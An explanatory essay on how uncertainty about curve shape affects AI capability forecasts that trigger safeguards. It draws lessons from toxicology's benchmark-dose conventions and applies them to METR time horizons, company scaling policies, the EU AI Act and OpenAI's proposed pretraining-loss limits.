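# Uncertainty about curve shape in AI capability forecasts that trigger safeguards: what toxicology's rules offer

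## Why the shape of the curve matters beyond the data

Forecasters of AI capabilities estimate when AI systems will be able to do things they cannot yet do. Most quantitative forecasts are extrapolations, made by fitting a curve to measurements of past systems and extending it to see when it reaches some level of interest. These dates now matter for policy because some rules and company policies require stronger safeguards at particular capability levels, and safeguards take time to build.

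The measurements rarely single out one curve. Quite different kinds of curve can fit the data about equally well and still reach the level in question years apart. Toxicologists have worked with a version of this problem for much longer. They test chemicals on animals at high doses, since only high doses cause enough harm to detect in a group of ordinary size. Regulators then have to decide what exposure is acceptable for people, who mostly encounter the chemical at far lower doses. Under the *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), assessors first use a fitted curve to find a dose near the low end of what the experiment could observe, and then extrapolate from that dose to the exposures that concern them.

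Regulators and AI forecasters both read a curve backwards. A dose-response curve gives the size or frequency of a harmful effect at each dose of a substance, but a regulator starts from a small risk and looks up the dose. A forecaster's curve gives capability at each date, or after each amount of training, but the forecaster starts from a capability and looks up the date it will be reached, called the crossing date. In both cases the answer usually lies outside the data, below the lowest dose tested or after the latest AI model measured.

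Many AI forecasters extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research nonprofit, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on each task, runs the AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon at success rate q as p⁻¹(q), where p(t) is the chance that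 a model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t, and p⁻¹ is the inverse of that success curve.

So a forecast built on time horizons inverts two curves, one to get each model's horizon and another to get from horizons to a date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons, so the exponential growth that METR plots is a finding, not an assumption built into the measurement. But the shape of the success curve matters too. METR assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible relation instead, they found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is then a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

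### Form and parameters

A curve's functional form is the kind of equation used to describe it, such as a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve. The parameters are the numbers fitted within that equation, such as a line's slope or an exponential's doubling time. In symbols, y = f(x; θ), where f is the form and θ the parameters. A forecaster who decides to fit an exponential has chosen f before estimating θ.

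Uncertainty about the parameters θ is the familiar kind that comes from noisy measurements. A different sample would have produced a slightly different slope. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, assuming that the curve's form f is correct. It excludes curves of any other form, however well they might fit. More data will narrow the interval, but if the new points fall where the rival curves nearly coincide, the interval will be just as vulnerable to a wrong choice of f.

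Toxicologists often have little outside the data to support their choice of curve. EPA concedes that without a model of the underlying biology, dose-response modelling is "largely a curve-fitting exercise". Yet the choice can change the result substantially. In a training exercise in *Benchmark Dose Modeling*, EPA scientists Davis, Gift and Zhao fit several curves to a single dataset and use each to estimate the dose that produces 10% extra risk. The estimate is 55 with a "first-degree multistage" curve, which is close to a straight line at low doses, 95 when a squared term is added, and 112 with an S-shaped curve called the log-probit.

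The confidence limits don't account for uncertainty about which curve is right. The lower 95% limit from the log-probit curve is 82, so an analyst who fitted only that curve would be quite confident that the dose is above 82, yet the best estimate from the first-degree curve is 55. The usual test of fit doesn't rule out the first-degree curve either, because its p-value is 0.28 and EPA's customary cut-off for a poor fit is 0.1. A 10% effect is about the smallest that most animal cancer studies can detect, so this twofold spread appears at the edge of the data, before any real extrapolation.

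### A chemical example

Extrapolation makes the spread between curves far larger. In an invented example, a chemical does no harm at dose zero, and its risk at other doses could follow either of two curves. Risk is 0.01 times the dose on the linear curve and 0.001 times the dose squared on the quadratic one. Both give a risk of 10% at dose 10. At dose 5 they give 5% and 2.5%, which in a group of 50 animals means two or three sick animals versus one or two, too small a difference to show which curve is right.

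Now a regulator asks which dose carries a risk of one in a million. The linear curve gives 0.0001, while the quadratic curve gives about 0.032, roughly 316 times more. Going from a 10% risk to one in a million divides the risk by 100,000. On the linear curve, the dose must fall by the same factor, but on the quadratic curve it only has to fall by the square root of 100,000, which is about 316.

An experiment with a dose of 20 would separate these two curves, since one predicts a 20% risk and the other 40%, but it could still miss a small linear term that matters at low doses. Suppose the true curve is the quadratic plus 0.0005 times the dose. At dose 10 the risk is then 10.5% instead of 10%, a difference too small for an ordinary animal study to detect. At very low doses, however, the linear term accounts for nearly all the risk, and the dose for a one-in-a-million risk drops from 0.032 to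 about 0.002, sixteen times lower. This is why Davis and colleagues warn against using a fitted curve to estimate very small risks, because curves that look alike at middle doses have different shapes near zero.

On another possible curve, the chemical does nothing below a certain dose. If harm is zero up to dose 1 and then rises in a straight line to 10% at dose 10, the one-in-a-million dose is just above 1, roughly ten thousand times the linear answer. Toxicologists call the point where harm begins a threshold. This is easy to confuse with a threshold in AI policy, which is a level of capability at which a rule or company policy requires stronger safeguards. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses one that the AI developer Anthropic has set for itself. It applies when AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before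 AI contributed much to AI research, and when AI's own contribution plausibly explains the speed-up.

People choose a capability threshold, whereas a toxicological threshold, if one exists, is a biological fact, and asserting one makes a claim about the shape of the curve. From here on, "no-effect dose" means the toxicological threshold, and "threshold" refers to AI capability. Davis and colleagues recommend against fitting a no-effect dose as a parameter because readers tend to give the resulting number more biological meaning than is justified.

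### An AI example

Suppose the best AI model today has a time horizon of 16 hours. That is roughly the limit of reliable data, because METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. Suppose also that the horizon is now doubling every 4 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that two forecasters settled on doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in April 2026.

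On the exponential curve, every doubling takes 4 months. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the version used here, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24. Growing from 16 hours to a horizon of H hours takes n = log₂(H/16) doublings. The exponential curve reaches that horizon in 4n months, and the superexponential curve reaches it in 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

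| Time horizon reached | Exponential | Superexponential | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 13.5 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 28 months | 21 months | 7 months |
| 250,000 hours (125 working years) | 56 months | 31 months | 25 months |

The choice of curve hardly matters for the nearest of these levels, but the superexponential curve cuts the time to the farthest by almost half. That curve becomes infinite at 40 months, because its endless series of doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … months) adds up to 40. The exponential curve is then at 16,384 hours, or about eight working years.

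An AI system has an infinite time horizon if its success rate never falls to 50%, however long the task. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours superexponential growth, starts from the expectation that some AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make their time horizons infinite. The infinity comes from the unit of measurement and does not imply unlimited intelligence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* proposes a mechanism, at least for software tasks with results that are easy to check: an AI that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep going indefinitely, and past some point each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last.

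Superexponential growth does not necessarily reach infinity at a finite date. If the doubling time shrank towards two months but never fell below that, the horizon would remain finite at every date. Many different curves are superexponential, so a forecaster who uses the term still has to say how fast the doubling time shrinks and whether it ever stops shrinking.

The two toy curves differ only slightly in the recent past. A year before the starting point, the exponential curve puts the horizon at 2 hours and the superexponential curve at a little under 3. Differences of that size are hard to measure. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. (Horizons of two or three hours are easier to estimate precisely, because METR has more tasks of that length.)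 Three years before the starting point, the toy curves differ more, with about 2 minutes on one and 14 on the other, so a long record gives some information about shape. But David Rein, a METR researcher interviewed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, thought it "really hard" to tell one kind of fit from another. The measurements may not improve quickly either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

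In the same example, an ordinary interval is good enough when the level is close. An error in today's horizon moves the exponential crossing date by the same amount for every level. If the true horizon is 8 hours rather than 16, every date is 4 months later. The interval Cotra reports spans more than three and a half doublings, or over 14 months of progress at this pace, which is longer than the whole forecast to 167 hours. For a level that close, measuring today's horizon more precisely helps more than arguing about the curve's shape.

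Far from the data, the choice of curve matters more than error in the doubling time. Suppose the doubling time could be off by 10% in either direction. That is a fair allowance for one source of error, uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's figures to reflect this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. With that allowance, the exponential curve reaches 250,000 hours in 50 to 61 months, while the superexponential curve reaches it in 31. Even a company that planned its safeguards around the early end of the exponential range would be about a year and a half late if the superexponential curve were right.

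Forecasters can try to include the second kind of uncertainty in the first by writing a more general equation. In the toy example, the 10% shortening could be a parameter, with zero giving the exponential curve and anything above zero a superexponential one. The AI Futures Model includes such a parameter, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing it alone could move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. An interval that allowed for this parameter would account for both curves. But if the data barely constrain the parameter, the interval's width comes mostly from the forecaster's prior beliefs, which differ among reasonable people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, count strong disagreement on this point among the main weaknesses of forecasting from time horizons.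 The more general equation also leaves out any curve shape that nobody thought to include.

One possible shape is the S-curve, on which growth slows and levels off. Its early part looks like an exponential, and METR notes that fitting an S-curve to that part alone can give very different ceilings after small changes in the data. On some of those curves, capability crosses the threshold decades from now or never. Uncertainty about the shape therefore means the crossing could come later or earlier than forecast, and a policy built only around the fastest curve could impose burdensome safeguards long before they are needed.

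### What toxicologists do about it

Chemical regulators have to act before they know which curve is right, and over time they have settled on three conventions for doing so. The first is to use the fitted curve only down to a dose near the edge of the data, called the benchmark dose, and to work from the lower confidence bound on that dose instead of the best estimate. The second is to fit several models and average their results, giving more weight to the models that the data support better. The third is to assume a cautious default curve, such as a straight line from the edge of the data down to zero, and to replace it only when evidence about how the chemical causes harm justifies a different shape.

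## How forecasts decide when AI safeguards apply

Safeguards have a lead time, the time needed to put them in place once someone decides to. A company whose safeguards aren't ready when they are needed has to stop and wait. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

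The alternative is to act early, at a capability below the dangerous one. How far below depends on how much capability will grow before the safeguards are ready, so any safety margin contains a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and needs another six to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test, and a year goes by before the safeguards exist. If time horizons double every 4 months, they grow eightfold in that year, so the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous horizon. On the superexponential curve from the earlier example, they grow by a similar amount, about tenfold. But if the safeguards take 18 months to build, the company has to allow for two years of growth, which is 64-fold on the exponential curve and about 415-fold on the superexponential one.

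Current rules involve extrapolation in three ways. Under a measured trigger, a developer tests its models and adds safeguards when one comes within some margin of a capability threshold. Some rules also call for a forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier. Others limit a proxy for danger that is easier to measure, such as training compute, so someone must extrapolate what level of the proxy is dangerous.

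### Measured triggers with a safety margin

Anthropic published the first company framework of this sort, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

The first version of the policy stated its margin as a number. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It would design the tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. If a model only just escaped a warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of that level. Nobody can measure this gap directly. Testers have to infer what score a model would get with a sixth of the compute needed to reach the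 dangerous level, which requires a curve relating compute to scores, and the policy let them choose the curve.

A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment under existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It also called for informal staff forecasts of whether more training, or better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, would raise its test results before the next full round. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which introduced risk reports every three to six months.

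Anthropic defines its threshold for automated AI research by the speed of progress instead of a level of capability. In version 3.0, the threshold applied when AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic then acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either overall progress in capabilities or researchers' productivity, and clarified the definition in version 3.1. These differ because researchers who become twice as productive with the same computing power may not advance capabilities twice as fast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update to this threshold.

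Applying a speed threshold requires an estimate of how fast AI was progressing before, which means fitting a curve to past data. Anthropic has fitted a straight line to its best models' scores on an internal capability index. The index adapts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model at the same time. Anthropic's version adds many benchmarks of its own, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

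Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight models, the latest of which was Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the line, within the margin of error. If Anthropic had fitted a curve that bent gently upward to the older models, Mythos Preview would have looked like a smaller departure from the trend.

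The measurement is also imprecise. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the threshold is a doubling of pace, the best estimate is right at the threshold, and the plausible range extends well to both sides of it. People with the same evidence will therefore act differently depending on whether they use the middle of that range, use the top, or wait for the bottom to pass 2.

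Google DeepMind builds a short forecast into its tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". In the February 2025 version, each early-warning test has an alert level, set to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. DeepMind can test more often or move the alert level if progress speeds up. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The choice of curve rarely matters much over a few months, so this arrangement is fairly robust if the safeguards don't take much longer than that to build.

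The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests a model before deploying it if it is more capable than earlier ones. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast future risks so that it would have lead time for safeguards. The 2025 version sets no numerical margin and doesn't require a dated forecast for deployment.

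Companies have sometimes left a safety margin by applying safeguards before they were sure a model needed them. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it did. This kind of margin doesn't require a forecast curve. It protects against tests that underrate the current model, but it gives no extra time to prepare for the next one.

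None of these three frameworks prescribes a functional form for extrapolation.

### Putting different thresholds on one scale

The companies word their thresholds so differently that it is hard to tell whether any two have promised the same thing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for comparing them. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. DeepMind's threshold depends on how much expected harm the model adds, so a model could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting DeepMind's. Anthropic's version 3.0 has no cyber threshold.

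The method translates such wording into expected harm. For each type of attack, the expected harm per year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all types of attack. A multiplier then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the model.

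Many attacks have several stages that must all succeed, so P, the chance that the whole attack succeeds, is the product of the chances at each stage. This makes harm rise steeply with capability. If an attack has four stages and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If the chance at each stage rises to 60%, the whole attack succeeds about 13% of the time. An evaluator who assumed that harm rises in proportion to the improvement at each stage would miss most of the increase.

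Even the best-supported number, the total annual harm from cybercrime without AI, has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion around a central estimate of $500 billion. If AI raised that harm by 1%, the addition would be between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, but Anterola and colleagues warn that the annual total and the legal figure don't measure the same thing. They use their own illustrative values for attack volumes, success rates and the release multiplier. Their evidence on capability comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which is repeatable but doesn't directly show how often real attacks would succeed, so someone still has to supply the curve that relates test scores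 to real harm.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a number. For automated AI research, they use the rate of progress instead. An auditor quantifies AI progress, establishes a baseline trend, and checks whether a new model breaks it. They consider this method usable now and think it covers the wording of all three companies. The result can depend on which curve the auditor chooses for the baseline, because a model that breaks a straight-line trend may fit a curved one.

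### Forecasts of when a tier will be reached

The European Union asks for dated forecasts. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. They must also state their assumptions and uncertainties.

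The code doesn't specify a curve. If a tier begins at a time horizon of 2,000 hours, a developer in the earlier example would expect to reach it in 28 months assuming exponential growth, or 21 months assuming superexponential growth. Developers could justify either date from the same data, and both would have complied with the code.

Those seven months can matter because the code ties a duty to what a developer foresees. Signatories must act before going further if the risk from a model is unacceptable, or if they can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. A developer whose forecast uses the slower curve can honestly say it doesn't foresee this yet.

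The chapter also requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out what a model can do, and for safeguards that work less well than expected. Each signatory decides how large to make it. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they define in advance, for example by training compute or stage of development. They review their whole framework at least once a year and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

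### Training compute as a stand-in

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Developers must also evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft.

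The notification duty involves an easy forecast. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, so a developer can estimate it before training starts. For example, a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer does not need a curve of capability against time, and checking at the planning stage leaves some time to spare.

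Setting the EU AI Act's threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP required a harder extrapolation, because legislators had to judge how much compute makes a model dangerous, and that amount changes as algorithms improve. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, notes that the models below 10²⁶ included some at the frontier of capability. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ as its threshold for frontier models, so a law that uses compute alone can miss some of the systems it was written for. The EU's lower threshold leaves more margin, and the Commission can amend it as technology changes, but the Act doesn't specify a curve for deciding when or by how much.

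### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different stand-in. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that much of the intelligence in modern AI comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. This first stage is called pretraining, and pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen. For N tokens,

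loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity, so "log-perplexity" is another name for it. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes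 "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone towards this is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but the passage doesn't set the first limit at a particular number and acknowledges that nobody knows what those capabilities will be. This is a weaker basis than a toxicologist would have. An animal study counts sick animals at each dose, which gives toxicologists a measured response to fit a curve to. Researchers have noted after the fact which abilities appeared at which values of pretraining loss, but they have no agreed scale of danger to plot against those values. In a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of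 Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, similarly said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values.

Pachocki also acknowledges that the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach, is unknown. It is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable even in principle. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the error that a better model could still avoid. If it were 0.3, the same fall would remove about a sixth. Without knowing the floor, forecasters can't tell how large an improvement the next fall of 0.08 would be.

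Planning safeguards around a loss limit requires a second extrapolation, to estimate when loss will reach that limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the fall in loss at about 0.156 a year since February 2026 and 0.022 a year before that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the recent pace and almost three years at the earlier one.

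### Equal loss, unequal capability

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

One is that loss misses whatever a model learns after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which developers train it by rewarding good results. Kaplan's figures, as collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

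| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but their scores on the index differ by 22 points. That is more than a year and a half of progress at the rate Anthropic found for its own models, 13.6 points a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap, with almost equal loss and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

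A limit on loss could even block the weaker of two models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) points out that any cap between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is stronger by Anthropic's measure. OpenAI's own record also supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A cap just below GPT-4's level would have let through nearly all of that period's progress.

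Kaplan next objects that developers could game the measure. They could change how they train a model so that its measured loss gets worse but the model gets no weaker, which would keep it on the permitted side of the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and it may not always be clear what counts as gaming. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging the measure would be easy, but thinks most plausible alternatives are even easier to game.

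The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If that is right, a cap could keep the measured amount of pretraining steady while the risk it is meant to indicate increased.

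Comparing companies is also a problem because each measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, and the one that divides it into 1,400 has a loss of 0.50. Davidmanheim warns that, for this reason, a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to a common limit than OpenAI's. Several OpenAI researchers answered that adjusting for the difference isn't hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

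Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These other measures are closer to what people worry about, but each would need its own threshold and margin.

Larsen and colleagues are more favourable to a cap, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. They worry that companies would keep improving their algorithms under the cap, and that capabilities would then jump if the cap were lifted or someone stole the algorithms. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Still, they expect that a cap would gain some time and that companies could add other limits later.

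Larsen and colleagues analyse a simpler version than Pachocki's, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss than today's best models for at least the next few months. Setting this limit doesn't require knowing whether danger begins at 0.70, 0.68 or somewhere else. They can do without the extrapolation because they think the case for slowing down is already strong enough. A developer that disagrees would still want to know what happens at 0.70 before agreeing to stop short of it.

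## Why AI progress data do not settle the curve

The frameworks leave the choice of curve shape to the forecaster, who has to base it on past progress. METR's time horizons are the obvious place to start, because they go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and range from seconds to hours. In 2026 several analysts fitted very different curves to them, and the data gave little reason to prefer one over another.

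### From test results to a trend line

METR first takes one AI model at a time and fits a logistic curve, a kind of S-curve, to its successes and failures on about 230 tasks. In a technical note from March 2026, METR gives the chance that a model succeeds on a task as

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and METR estimates h and β from the results. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

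METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log h = a + b × (release date)

A straight line with slope b on a logarithmic scale is an exponential with a doubling time of (log 2)/b. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which disputes METR's conclusion, quotes an R² of 0.98 for METR's line, meaning that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This does not settle the curve's shape, because over so many doublings a straight line would fit almost any steadily rising curve well. For example, if growth sped up gradually over six years, from one doubling every 8 months to one every 4, a straight line through perfect measurements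 would still have an R² of about 0.99.

The logistic success curve is also an assumption, and it matters most for the newest models. It implies that a strong model will almost certainly succeed on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which moves the 50% crossing to a longer task. METR tested this by altering Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Other reasonable success curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

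An error that affects mainly the strongest models bends the trend line, while one that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor only moves the line up or down. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 12 hours. That increase implies a doubling time of 2 months, which looks like superexponential growth. But when METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to about 7 hours. If Opus 4.5's stayed near 5 hours, the doubling time was almost 5 months, which is slower than the recent trend.

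Errors in task lengths could also bend the trend line, because METR has only estimates of how long a person would take for most of the longest tasks. Writing for METR, one of the original paper's main authors relays a colleague's warning that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling time robust but could not test one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and correcting for this could change the doubling time.

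Even if timings were perfect, the time a task takes humans would be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and they put GPT-4's horizon within that range, at 4 minutes. Models whose ability improved steadily would move through the range quickly, so progress measured by the horizon would appear to speed up and then slow down.

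### Four curves through the same points

A reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaces METR's two steps with a single Bayesian model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions. Each AI model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty d and a parameter a that measures how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. The chance of success is σ(a × (θ − d)). Average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

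The analyst then fits four curves for how ability depends on release date. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, because difficulty is linear in the logarithm of time. A quadratic gives superexponential growth. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating S-curve levels off. The analyst scores each curve on how well it predicts results left out of the fit. The scores differ by at most about 6 points, which the analyst treats as a tie.

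| Curve for ability | One-month horizon: mean | 95% interval | 125-year horizon: mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never crosses | – | almost never crosses | – |

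The three rising curves give mean dates at most 10 months apart for the one-month horizon and up to 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. For the longer horizon, the linear curve's interval begins a year and a half after the quadratic's mean date. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were right. The analyst warns that the intervals are too narrow even if the curve is right, because the model leaves out uncertainty in the human times.

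The month in this table seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, not the 167 working hours that METR uses. At the analyst's doubling time of 4.3 months for the linear curve, a horizon of 5 hours in late 2025 grows to 167 hours around September 2027 and 730 hours around June 2028. The table's date of September 2028 is much closer to the June 2028 date. The linear date for a horizon of one working month should therefore be about nine months earlier.

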